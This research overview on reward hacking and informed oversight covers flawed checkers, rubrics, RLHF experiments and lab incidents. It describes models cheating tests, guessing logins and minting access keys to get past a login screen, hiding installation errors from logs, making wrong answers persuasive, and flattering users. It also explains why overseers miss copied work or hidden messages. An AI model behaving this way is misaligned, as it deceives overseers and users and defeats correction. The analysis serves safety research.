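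Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the model may use any random policy, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This remains true when the model is limited to policies close to the best. Language models pick their words at random from learned probabilities, so the result applies to them, and designers can't expect to avoid the problem by writing a simpler version of what they want.

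The result is more favorable for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable reward usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this by requiring that the policies differ in more than one dimension. If they all lie along a single line, any reward that distinguishes them must rank them either in the right order or exactly backwards.

A hackable reward may never be hacked, because training may never reach the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a case as reward hacking only if the trained policy has a lower true reward than the policy that designers started with. This definition is closer to what someone approving a model wants to know, but it would not count a training run that made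 a model much better and then lost half of the improvement.

### Answer keys and proof checkers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and returns the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with the recent progress of models that reason through problems step by step.

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The model can use any method, including one the designers don't know, but the check doesn't show whether the method was sound. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns full reward a quarter of the time. Somebody also has to know the answers, although designers can sometimes avoid having to solve a question by building it from its answer. For example, they can multiply two large prime numbers, then give the model the product and ask for the primes.

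A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic, so it needs no answer key. It will accept a correct proof even if no mathematician could have written it or could read it in a lifetime. Proof checking is close to the limit of how far a model's ability can safely exceed that of the person who designed its test.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a designer wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The formal statement should be that for every number *N*, there is such a pair in which both primes are larger than *N*. If the designer leaves out "larger than *N*", the checker will accept a one-line proof using 3 and 5, which is valid but doesn't prove what the designer wanted. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people can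 check it carefully, though they also have to check every definition it relies on.

### When wrong programs pass the tests

For computer programs, designers usually write tests that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. How much this matters depends on how hard the task is.

Suppose every correct program passes, and a share *f* of wrong programs pass too. If a share *p* of the model's attempts are correct, then:

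share of accepted programs that are wrong = (1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If *f* is 5%, the results for 10,000 attempts are:

| Attempts that are correct | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 49% |
| 2% | 200 | 490 | 71% |
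| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

The tests are equally good in every row, but on harder tasks fewer of the programs that pass are correct. To keep wrong programs at 5% of those that pass when only 2% of attempts are correct, designers would need tests that let through about one in 900 wrong programs, instead of one in 20.

Training then rewards all the accepted programs equally. In the 2% row, the best policy under a very weak penalty for change would produce only programs that pass, and 71% of them would be wrong. If a wrong program is no worse than a rejected one, this is still a big improvement, because the share of correct programs rises from 2% to 29%. But if people use every program that passes, and a wrong one does as much damage as a correct one does good, the average value of an attempt falls from about −0.03 to −0.42. The same training run is then reward hacking even by the more lenient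 definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

Real training could easily do worse than this. A trick for passing the tests without solving the task may work on thousands of tasks, while the model has to solve each task separately to earn reward honestly. The 5% would then grow during training.

Tests that reject correct programs do less harm than tests that accept incorrect ones, because they waste good attempts but don't reward bad ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the difference by deliberately introducing errors into its checkers. With overly lenient checkers, the harm to training grew 2.3 times as steeply with the size of the error as it did with overly strict ones. The experiments used small, 4-billion-parameter models on one kind of task, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere.

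Designers can look for lenient checks before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and calls to software tools. Each bug let through a class of wrong answers, and simple search methods found those answers and earned high rewards. The paper recommends fuzzing checkers (feeding them large numbers of odd or altered inputs) and comparing strict and permissive versions of the same checker. Designers can then examine the answers on which the two versions disagree.

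### Rubrics

For many tasks, no program can recognise a good answer. Designers increasingly use rubrics to train models on these tasks, such as answering medical questions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard method for tasks without verifiable answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a rubric becomes a reward. Each question has its own criteria, with positive weights for things the answer should do and negative weights for things it shouldn't. A grading model decides whether each criterion holds, and then:

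reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose a rubric about painkillers gives 5 for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and −2 for recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. An answer that states the dose and avoids the dangerous combination, but doesn't say when to see a doctor, scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An answer that states the dose and says when to see a doctor, but also recommends the dangerous combination, scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Every criterion in this rubric is sensible, and the grader has made no mistakes, but training would favour the dangerous answer.

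Mahmoud and colleagues studied two ways that training with rubrics can go wrong. The grading model may give credit that an answer doesn't deserve, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the graders' decisions.

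Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the weak grader had wrongly given credit on about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure measures something different from the share of new credit rejected, but the comparison suggests that a grader's error rate on ordinary answers can greatly understate its error rate on the answers a model learns to give when trained with it.

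The graders mostly erred by giving credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

A stronger grader did not fix gaps in the rubric. When judging medical answers by the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

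The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts and warnings that a good answer contains than to list every way it could be misleading. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and the panel members were models, not doctors. But model judges are often biased towards long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is fairly convincing.

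*Rubric Dropout* reduces hacking by ignoring a random selection of criteria, ideally 30–50% of them, at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to rely on fooling the grader about any particular criterion. The method improved scores from a stronger grader by up to 7%, but it can't penalise a flaw that the designers never listed.

### Two cases from laboratories

The boat did little harm, and researchers deliberately set up many of the experiments above. Developers have also found reward hacking while training their own products.

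Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Some training tasks asked the model to use a computer with a login screen but gave it no password. The model could earn reward by guessing common login details or, in more extreme cases, by creating new access keys. The designers wanted the model to do the task by permitted means, but their scoring rule rewarded getting past the login screen.

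Anthropic then tested whether the behaviour carried over to other computer tasks. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details every time, and went further in about 20% of attempts. Every other released Claude model in the test also guessed every time, so the test doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from this training run.

A wider check found that around half of the computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left an easy opportunity for it. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training. It had tested new environments for such flaws beforehand, but with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the tricks. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its tests.

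The results for coding looked much better. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Trying to cheat was much more common than succeeding. On the tasks Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, 20% to 28% of each model's attempts showed signs of looking for answers or hidden tests. These figures include only the cheating that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could recognise.

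In the second case, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, starting with GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, that is nearly 80 times the rate in other settings.

OpenAI used its coding agent to compare training outputs that mentioned these creatures with similar outputs that didn't. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, one reward signal consistently scored the creature versions higher. The habit had spread beyond the setting where the designers had rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

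Goblins are easy to notice. If the same signal had slightly favoured answers that sounded sure of themselves, employees might never have asked why.

### Can designers patch the rules?

Designers can often stop a model from exploiting a rule by fixing the rule once they notice. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test for AI agents, researchers used their automatic checker as a reward, and an agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its answers, which led the grading model to accept wrong ones. The researchers added a check on the style of the answers, and the exploit stopped.

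Designers can also look for exploits in advance. Gaia2's checker was tested on correct answers altered in ways that should or shouldn't matter, to see whether it could tell the difference. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training. It criticises methods that update rubrics during training because they respond only to behaviour the model has already shown. Anthropic found that weaker models could find more of the tricks used by later, stronger ones when given much more computing time and better instructions. Designers may therefore be able to find exploits before a somewhat more capable model does by searching harder.

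All of these methods require a person or another model to recognise an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants known exploits in its tasks, so that a program can record each time an agent uses one. The count is reliable but covers only the planted exploits. Patching has a similar limit, because designers can patch only the exploits they recognise. Suppose a scoring rule has 100 exploits and its designers recognise and patch 90 of them. A model under strong pressure to score well will then learn the other ten, and the designers' reviews will find no cheating.

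Designers can sometimes tell that training has stopped helping without knowing why. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned what the rubric asked for. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak grader's scores kept rising. Designers could use this measure to decide when to stop, but it would not have revealed the gaps in the rubric. With the strong grader, the difference kept shrinking to the end, even as the panel came to prefer the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

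Human feedback can also correct a written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method won't produce a policy worse than a chosen reference policy. However, this kind of guarantee depends on feedback that reflects the true reward, so the people giving feedback must be able to recognize bad results.

How long patching keeps working therefore depends on how easily overseers can spot the exploits. Any programmer who reads a program that passes its tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers will see the trick and can add random inputs. But if a program passes because its one serious fault appears only when two rare events happen within the same millisecond, the programmer may read every line, approve it, and never learn that the tests needed another case.

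## Why a more capable overseer can still misjudge

An expert programmer can approve a faulty program written by a model that is worse at programming. Part of the explanation is Christiano's 2016 argument that the overseer must be smarter than the model and also better informed about how good the particular output is. The model has an advantage here because the computation that produced the output contains evidence, such as which source it used, that the overseer may never see.

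### Why better information is enough

A better-informed overseer has all the information the model has about the value of the output, and may have more. The model's information includes anything its computation uses, even if the model couldn't put it into words.

The forum contributor jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the condition in terms of estimates. Let *U* be an output's true value and *B* the overseer's score, which is the overseer's best estimate of *U*. The score must be an efficient estimate relative to the model, meaning that the model can't predict whether it will be too high or too low. Then, given everything the model knows:

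expected *B* = expected *U*

From the model's viewpoint, the output with the highest expected score is therefore also the output with the highest expected value.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the overseer scores an answer by estimating its worth. Given what the model knows, its answer has a 70% chance of being right. The overseer knows the same things and also runs a test that all right answers and a third of wrong answers pass. The answer has an 80% chance of passing (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3). If it passes, it scores 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and if it fails, it scores 0. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, the same as it would be without the test. The model can raise its expected score only by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

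Now suppose the model's computation has revealed a fatal mistake in the answer that the overseer doesn't know about. The answer is worth 0, but it still has a one-in-three chance of passing the test and scoring 0.875, so its expected score is about 0.29. If the model would score only 0.1 by admitting that it has no answer, training will favour submitting the wrong answer. This happens because the overseer lacks a fact that the model has, even though the overseer's ability and the quality of the test haven't changed.

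Theorists have proved that a similar condition determines when an AI can leave a decision to a person. In their game, an AI can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. If the person is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always wait, even if neither knows all the facts. If the person knows less than the AI, the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch.

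### Copying takes one source, checking takes all of them

Christiano's main example is a model that is asked to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with some changes. The model needs to look at only one picture, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to be sure it is original.

Suppose there are a million pictures and the overseer has time to check 10,000 of them, chosen at random. If the model copies one of the million, the overseer will find the source 1% of the time. An overseer who works ten times as fast will still miss it 90% of the time. A good search tool would help a lot with exact copies, but to catch altered copies it would have to recognise the source despite the model's changes.

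Training on demonstrations instead doesn't solve the problem. Christiano considered training a second model, the discriminator, to tell the overseer's pictures from the model's, and rewarding the model for fooling it. The overseer's pictures would all be original, but the discriminator would have just as much trouble recognising a copy. Designers also couldn't let the discriminator look inside the model, because it has to work out whether a picture came from the model or the overseer without being told.

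### Cheating with a one-way function

A sufficiently clever overseer might find a shortcut for detecting copies. To rule this out, jessicat replaces the pictures with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but extremely hard to reverse. SHA-256, for example, turns an input into a string of 256 zeros and ones in a tiny fraction of a second, and its designers intended that nobody could work back from the string to the input.

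The overseer asks for a string that did *not* come from putting a short input beginning with 111 into the function. An honest model can flip a coin 256 times. A cheating model can pick a short input beginning with 111 and run the function on it. The overseer can't tell the two strings apart, so it can't reward only the honest model.

If the short inputs have 100 binary digits after the 111, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them. The cheating model needs to calculate the function only once, while an overseer trying a trillion inputs every second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. An overseer a thousand times faster would still need about 40 million years.

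jessicat gives a more realistic example than the string, with the same structure. A designer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If the overseer can't detect the messages, it has to give every cat picture the same score, so training gives the model no reason to leave the messages out.

Some tasks that look equally difficult have an easy solution. If the overseer wants a string that *did* come from an input beginning with 111, the model can reveal the input, and the overseer can check it immediately. This also works when a model fills in part of a huge Sudoku that has many solutions. The overseer may not be able to tell whether the part fits into any complete solution, but the model can show the complete solution it took the part from.

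A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of jessicat's page, explains the difference. In the easy cases, there is a short proof that the output is good, and the model can earn more reward by providing it. With hidden messages and copied pictures, the only short proof is that the output is *bad*, and the model loses reward by providing it, so someone else needs a reason to look for it.

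For the string, designers could require the model to use a source of randomness that the overseer can check. But jessicat doubts that this would help with very different tasks, and there is no obvious equivalent for an essay.

### When copying pays

An overseer doesn't have to catch every copy, because training compares copying with honest work. Suppose a picture that passes as original and good scores 1, while a failed attempt or a detected copy scores 0. If honest work succeeds 30% of the time and the overseer catches 60% of copies, then:

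honest work: expected score = 0.3

copying: expected score = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

Training will favour copying, even though the overseer catches most copies and a copy is worth nothing. In general, copying wins whenever:

1 − detection rate > honest success rate

Weaker models therefore have more to gain from copying. With the same overseer, a model that succeeds honestly only 10% of the time can quadruple its score by copying, but one that succeeds half of the time would lower its score. For the same reason, a model may learn to copy early in training, when it is bad at drawing, and then get too little drawing practice to become good.

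A more capable model may also be better at disguising its sources. If honest success rises to 50% but detection falls to 40%, copying again scores higher than honest work, at 0.6 against 0.5. False accusations also lower the score for honest work. If the overseer in the original example rejected a fifth of successful honest pictures as copies, honest work would score only 0.24.

Designers could make the punishment larger. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, quoting Jeremy Bentham's advice that less certain punishments should be more severe. If *d* is the detection rate and a detected copy scores −1/*d*, copying has an expected score of:

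(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × (−1/*d*) = −*d*

This is negative however small *d* is. An overseer who catches one copy in a thousand could, in theory, deter them all by giving each detected copy a score of −1,000.

In practice, a reinforcement learning model has to learn about the penalty from experience. A model that copies 100 times has a 90% chance of never being caught, and it gets full reward for every copy that goes undetected. A critic of the proposal estimated the number of examples needed as the variance of the reward divided by the square of the acceptable error. By that estimate, the model would have to copy roughly 100,000 times to learn the average reward for copying to within about 0.1. Designers could show it invented examples of plagiarism being punished, but it might learn to avoid only the methods in those examples.

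Saunders points out that the penalty has other drawbacks. A model trying to avoid accidental plagiarism may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because there are many more books about Shakespeare that could expose an accidental resemblance. The penalty also pushes the model towards work whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect. Designers must also estimate the detection rate, although an estimate that is too low still deters copying the model knows about.

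### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

In the picture example, the overseer sees the whole output but doesn't know where it came from. When a model works as an agent, overseers may also miss part of the result, because they might, for example, read a log of its actions without seeing what happened on the computer.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF in this situation. They assume that people form a belief about what happened from what they can see, and choose the outcome that looks better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if people had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise its apparent value. For any policy:

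apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

This equation leads to two kinds of failure, each defined by comparison with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** people overestimate the policy's results by more, and its apparent value is higher.
- **Overjustification:** people underestimate the policy's results by less, but its true value is lower. The policy has spent effort on looking good at the expense of doing well.

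Suppose RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one. That policy appears better but is actually worse, so compared with the best policy, people must overestimate its value more on average, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues use this argument to prove that at least one of the two failures must occur, provided that what happened fully determines what people see. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, and it also applies to DPO.

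In one of their examples, an agent first installs drivers for a graphics chip and then tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on the chip. The human overseer reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that throws away error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation is worth 10, a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden failure is worth −6. If the installation works half of the time, and the overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a log with no message about CUDA conceals a failure, the agent's options look like this:

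| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors. The overseer dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, but can't be sure that a silent log conceals one. If the overseer thinks a silent log is equally likely to be worth −6 (a hidden failure) or 0 (no failure), its expected value is −3, which is better than the certain −5 for a visible error. RLHF would favour showing errors only if the overseer were more than 83% sure that a silent log hid a failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where this calculation predicts.

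More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the overseer is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping has a true value of 1 but an apparent value of −4.4, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt the installation and show the errors, which has a true value of −2.5. In another of the paper's examples, successful installations leave no message, and no level of trust leads to the right behaviour. A trusting overseer trains the agent to skip the installation, and a distrustful one trains it to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

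Lang and colleagues also tried telling the training algorithm what the overseer believed when making each choice. This led to the best policy in three of four test cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the remaining case, the log of a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors, so the overseer's choices couldn't show how much the overseer disliked the trick. The method also requires designers to know the overseer's beliefs, which vary from person to person.

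These are tiny artificial problems with simulated overseers who calculate averages perfectly. They show how the failures arise, but we need the experiments in the next section to learn how common they are with real people. Lang and colleagues argue that their assumptions are optimistic and that problems in practice should be at least as bad. They also describe an unrealistic case in which the problem disappears because the overseer knows exactly how the agent chooses its actions and reasons perfectly about the results. Such an overseer could give correct feedback without seeing the log.

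### Showing the overseer how the output came about

The natural remedy is to give the overseer the missing information. If a model copies a picture by looking at it while drawing, designers can record which pictures it looked at and show them to the overseer. The overseer then has to compare the drawing with only those pictures instead of a million.

This is much harder if the model memorised the picture during training. The picture is then spread across millions or billions of the model's internal numbers, and there is no record of the model accessing it. As jessicat notes, an overseer who sees the model's computation has to understand something about how the model works to make use of what they see. A person who could read every number in the model might still not know that some of them encode a particular picture.

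But overseers only need to know the facts a model has learned that bear on the value of its output, which may be far less than everything about the model. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but the fitted line probably doesn't contain any knowledge that its user lacks.

Designers could also train the model to explain itself, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and the pictures it was trained on. Christiano noted that this conflicts with training it to get high scores, because a useful explanation sometimes lowers the score.

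In the earlier example, honest work scored 0.3 and copying scored 0.4. Suppose designers add a bonus for information that helps the overseer judge the picture, and a model that works honestly has nothing to disclose. A model that copies and confesses gets 0 for the picture, plus the bonus. The best choice is then to copy and keep quiet if the bonus is less than 0.4, or to copy and confess if it is more, so honest work is not the best choice whatever the size of the bonus.

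In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders suggests rewarding only *new* information. The first time a model uses a trick and explains it, both the output and the explanation score highly. The overseer remembers the explanation, so the same trick scores badly next time and explaining it again earns no reward. In our example, the explanations only have to raise the detection rate from 60% to just over 70% for honest work to score higher on average.

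This is a clever way to remove the conflict, but Saunders lists several problems. Each kind of explanation earns a reward only once, which gives the model little to learn from. A model may also be able to use a trick long before it can explain it, and until then overseers wouldn't know anything was wrong. Finally, an explanation has to help overseers with future cases, and one like "I copied this painting" exposes a single copy without helping them much to spot others.

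### Is it enough to reject what overseers can't understand?

In an online discussion of Christiano's proposals, a reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the model to actions the overseer could understand, but designers could improve the overseer later.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and the rule would forbid all of them. A better overseer might eventually understand today's actions, but by then the model would be capable of more sophisticated ones. Elsewhere, Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do for them.

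The reader then suggested that the overseer could approve actions that had visibly worked, without knowing why they had worked. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the model may know that an action only appeared to work. Suppose a model protects a computer network and gets a high score whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack. It could earn that score by stopping attacks or by disabling the system that detects them.

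The reader then suggested that the overseer ask, "If I'd thought of this myself, how much would I approve?" Overseers also overlook some consequences of their own decisions, so it isn't obvious why a model's suggestions should be worse. Christiano answered that people who come up with a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works. They would face the same danger only if they found the plan by luck or by a very powerful search. Training is such a search, so an action it finds may look good only because the overseer has missed something.

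An overseer might have less to work out if the model explained its action. Christiano thought that overseers would sometimes need help seeing why an action is bad, and that a model can learn complicated patterns from its training data that no short hint would convey. Another participant described a model that searches for a harmful plan that has a normal-sounding explanation. The reader objected that further training should favour models that care only about looking good, because models with a harmful aim would earn less reward. The reply was that this is true in theory, but real training doesn't reliably find the policy with the highest reward.

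The rule of accepting only what the overseer understands seems sensible where a mistake would be much worse than a missed opportunity. A hospital, for example, might reasonably accept only treatment plans that its doctors can follow. But the rule doesn't solve the problem it was meant to solve. An overseer can understand a copied picture perfectly well as a picture and approve it without ever learning that it is a copy. Christiano made the same point about any action. Each has many consequences that overseers understand and many that they don't, so they can miss a harmful one even when the gap in their understanding is very ordinary.

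### Errors that the model doesn't know about

Christiano hoped that if overseers knew how a model had produced its output, they would also be safe from outputs that exploit their biases. A smart overseer who learns that the model chose a phrase to flatter them can ignore the flattery.

Other researchers pointed out that training can find such outputs without the model knowing it is exploiting anything. This is probably what happened with the reward signal that favoured goblins, described earlier. The model didn't need any information about why mentions of goblins scored well. An overseer who knew everything the model knew would have found no plan to exploit the reward.

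Training can favor outputs that the overseer overrates, even if the model's expected score for each output equals its expected value. That equality describes what the model can predict, but training responds to the scores that outputs actually get. Suppose 1,000 outputs are equally good, and the overseer's scores have unpredictable errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring output will typically be overrated by about 0.32. If the overseer makes the same error each time that output appears, training will make it more common. The model has now learned something about the overseer's errors that the overseer doesn't know, so the overseer is no longer better informed.

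Christiano later tried to define the condition more precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*, which introduces "ascription universality". The term is meant to describe an overseer that is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Critics noted that this may still be too weak if it covers only the finished model. A training run might search through many harmful strategies and produce a model that stores the best one like an entry in a table, without the reasoning that selected it. They concluded that the overseer has to be better informed than the whole training process.

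One suggestion is to inspect the model repeatedly during training and, if an exploit appears, restart training from the last version without it. This depends on the model changing gradually enough that an overseer who understood one version can understand the next.

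## What training produces when overseers fall behind

When overseers can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, training can still make the outputs more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this using tasks where the researchers knew the right answers but the people judging the outputs did not.

### An experiment with hurried judges

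In one task, the model read multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), picked one of two answers and argued for it. Several people who read the passages without a time limit had already settled the right answers. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

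Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task and then applied reinforcement learning. They tried two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

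The judges were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who knew Python well. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own inputs. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
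|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first column, the judges ended up doing worse than a coin flip.

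The share of correct outputs hardly changed, so we can work out where the extra approval went. Each additional wrong output that judges accept raises both approval and the error rate. Each additional right output they accept raises approval but lowers the error rate. Therefore:

rise in wrong outputs accepted = (rise in approval + rise in error rate) / 2

For programming, this gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the general reward model, it gives 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval. With the other reward model, it gives 10.8 points, which is more than the rise, so the judges must also have accepted fewer right answers than before.

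The judges' comments help explain why they were fooled. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or offered irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and backed by invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer functions, so judges relied more on running tests. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed its judge's first test, while the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but every test its judge wrote.

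The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment, which also rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model for being correct. Correctness rose, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward made wrong answers persuasive, and that reinforcement learning doesn't do so automatically.

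The researchers tried to detect the model's faulty code with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

### How weak were the judges?

The judges had three minutes, in which most people can read about a fifth of a 3,800-word passage. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, so they were barely qualified to begin with. The students had more time for each program, but they used more than nine of their ten minutes on average and might well have done better with an hour. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the judges' skill, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the effect careful experts would have avoided.

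Plenty of real feedback comes from people in a hurry. Wen and colleagues point out that companies train and advertise models using ratings from anonymous users who may spend a minute on each. The experiment gives reason to distrust that kind of feedback, but much less reason to distrust a specialist who spends a day checking an answer.

The reading task has a second weakness. According to the paper's summary of its training data, the model and the reward models received the question and the two options but not the passage. The reward model trained for this task also received the argument. If the passage was missing, the model had little basis for choosing the right answer, and the reward models couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, so the problem may come more from the reward model than from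 them. The experiment would still show that arguments optimised to convince a poorly informed scorer also convince hurried people, but it would be weaker evidence of what happens when a model *could* improve honestly.

The programming result avoids this problem because the model saw the whole task. But its reward came from two easy tests, a much weaker check than most developers would use today. The reward agreed with the judges' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as the judges agreed with each other (0.63), so it imitated these judges reasonably well.

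### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, its routine tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good results from users, a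 decision it later called wrong.

Users recognised the flattery as a problem within days, but the ratings didn't capture their objection. Somebody can enjoy a single flattering reply and still object to a chatbot that flatters everyone about everything, and a thumbs-up on one reply records only the enjoyment. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so we can't say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

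### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn something more general than flattery, which is to work out what its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) rewards and do that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking. The boat that circled its targets was hacking its reward, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides against faking its test results only because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

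Reward-seeking is hard to detect while overseers understand the task better than the model does. If the grader rewards exactly what the designers want, a reward-seeking model will behave the same way as one that does what the designers want. The two will behave differently when the grader makes mistakes, but by then the overseers may be unable to see the difference.

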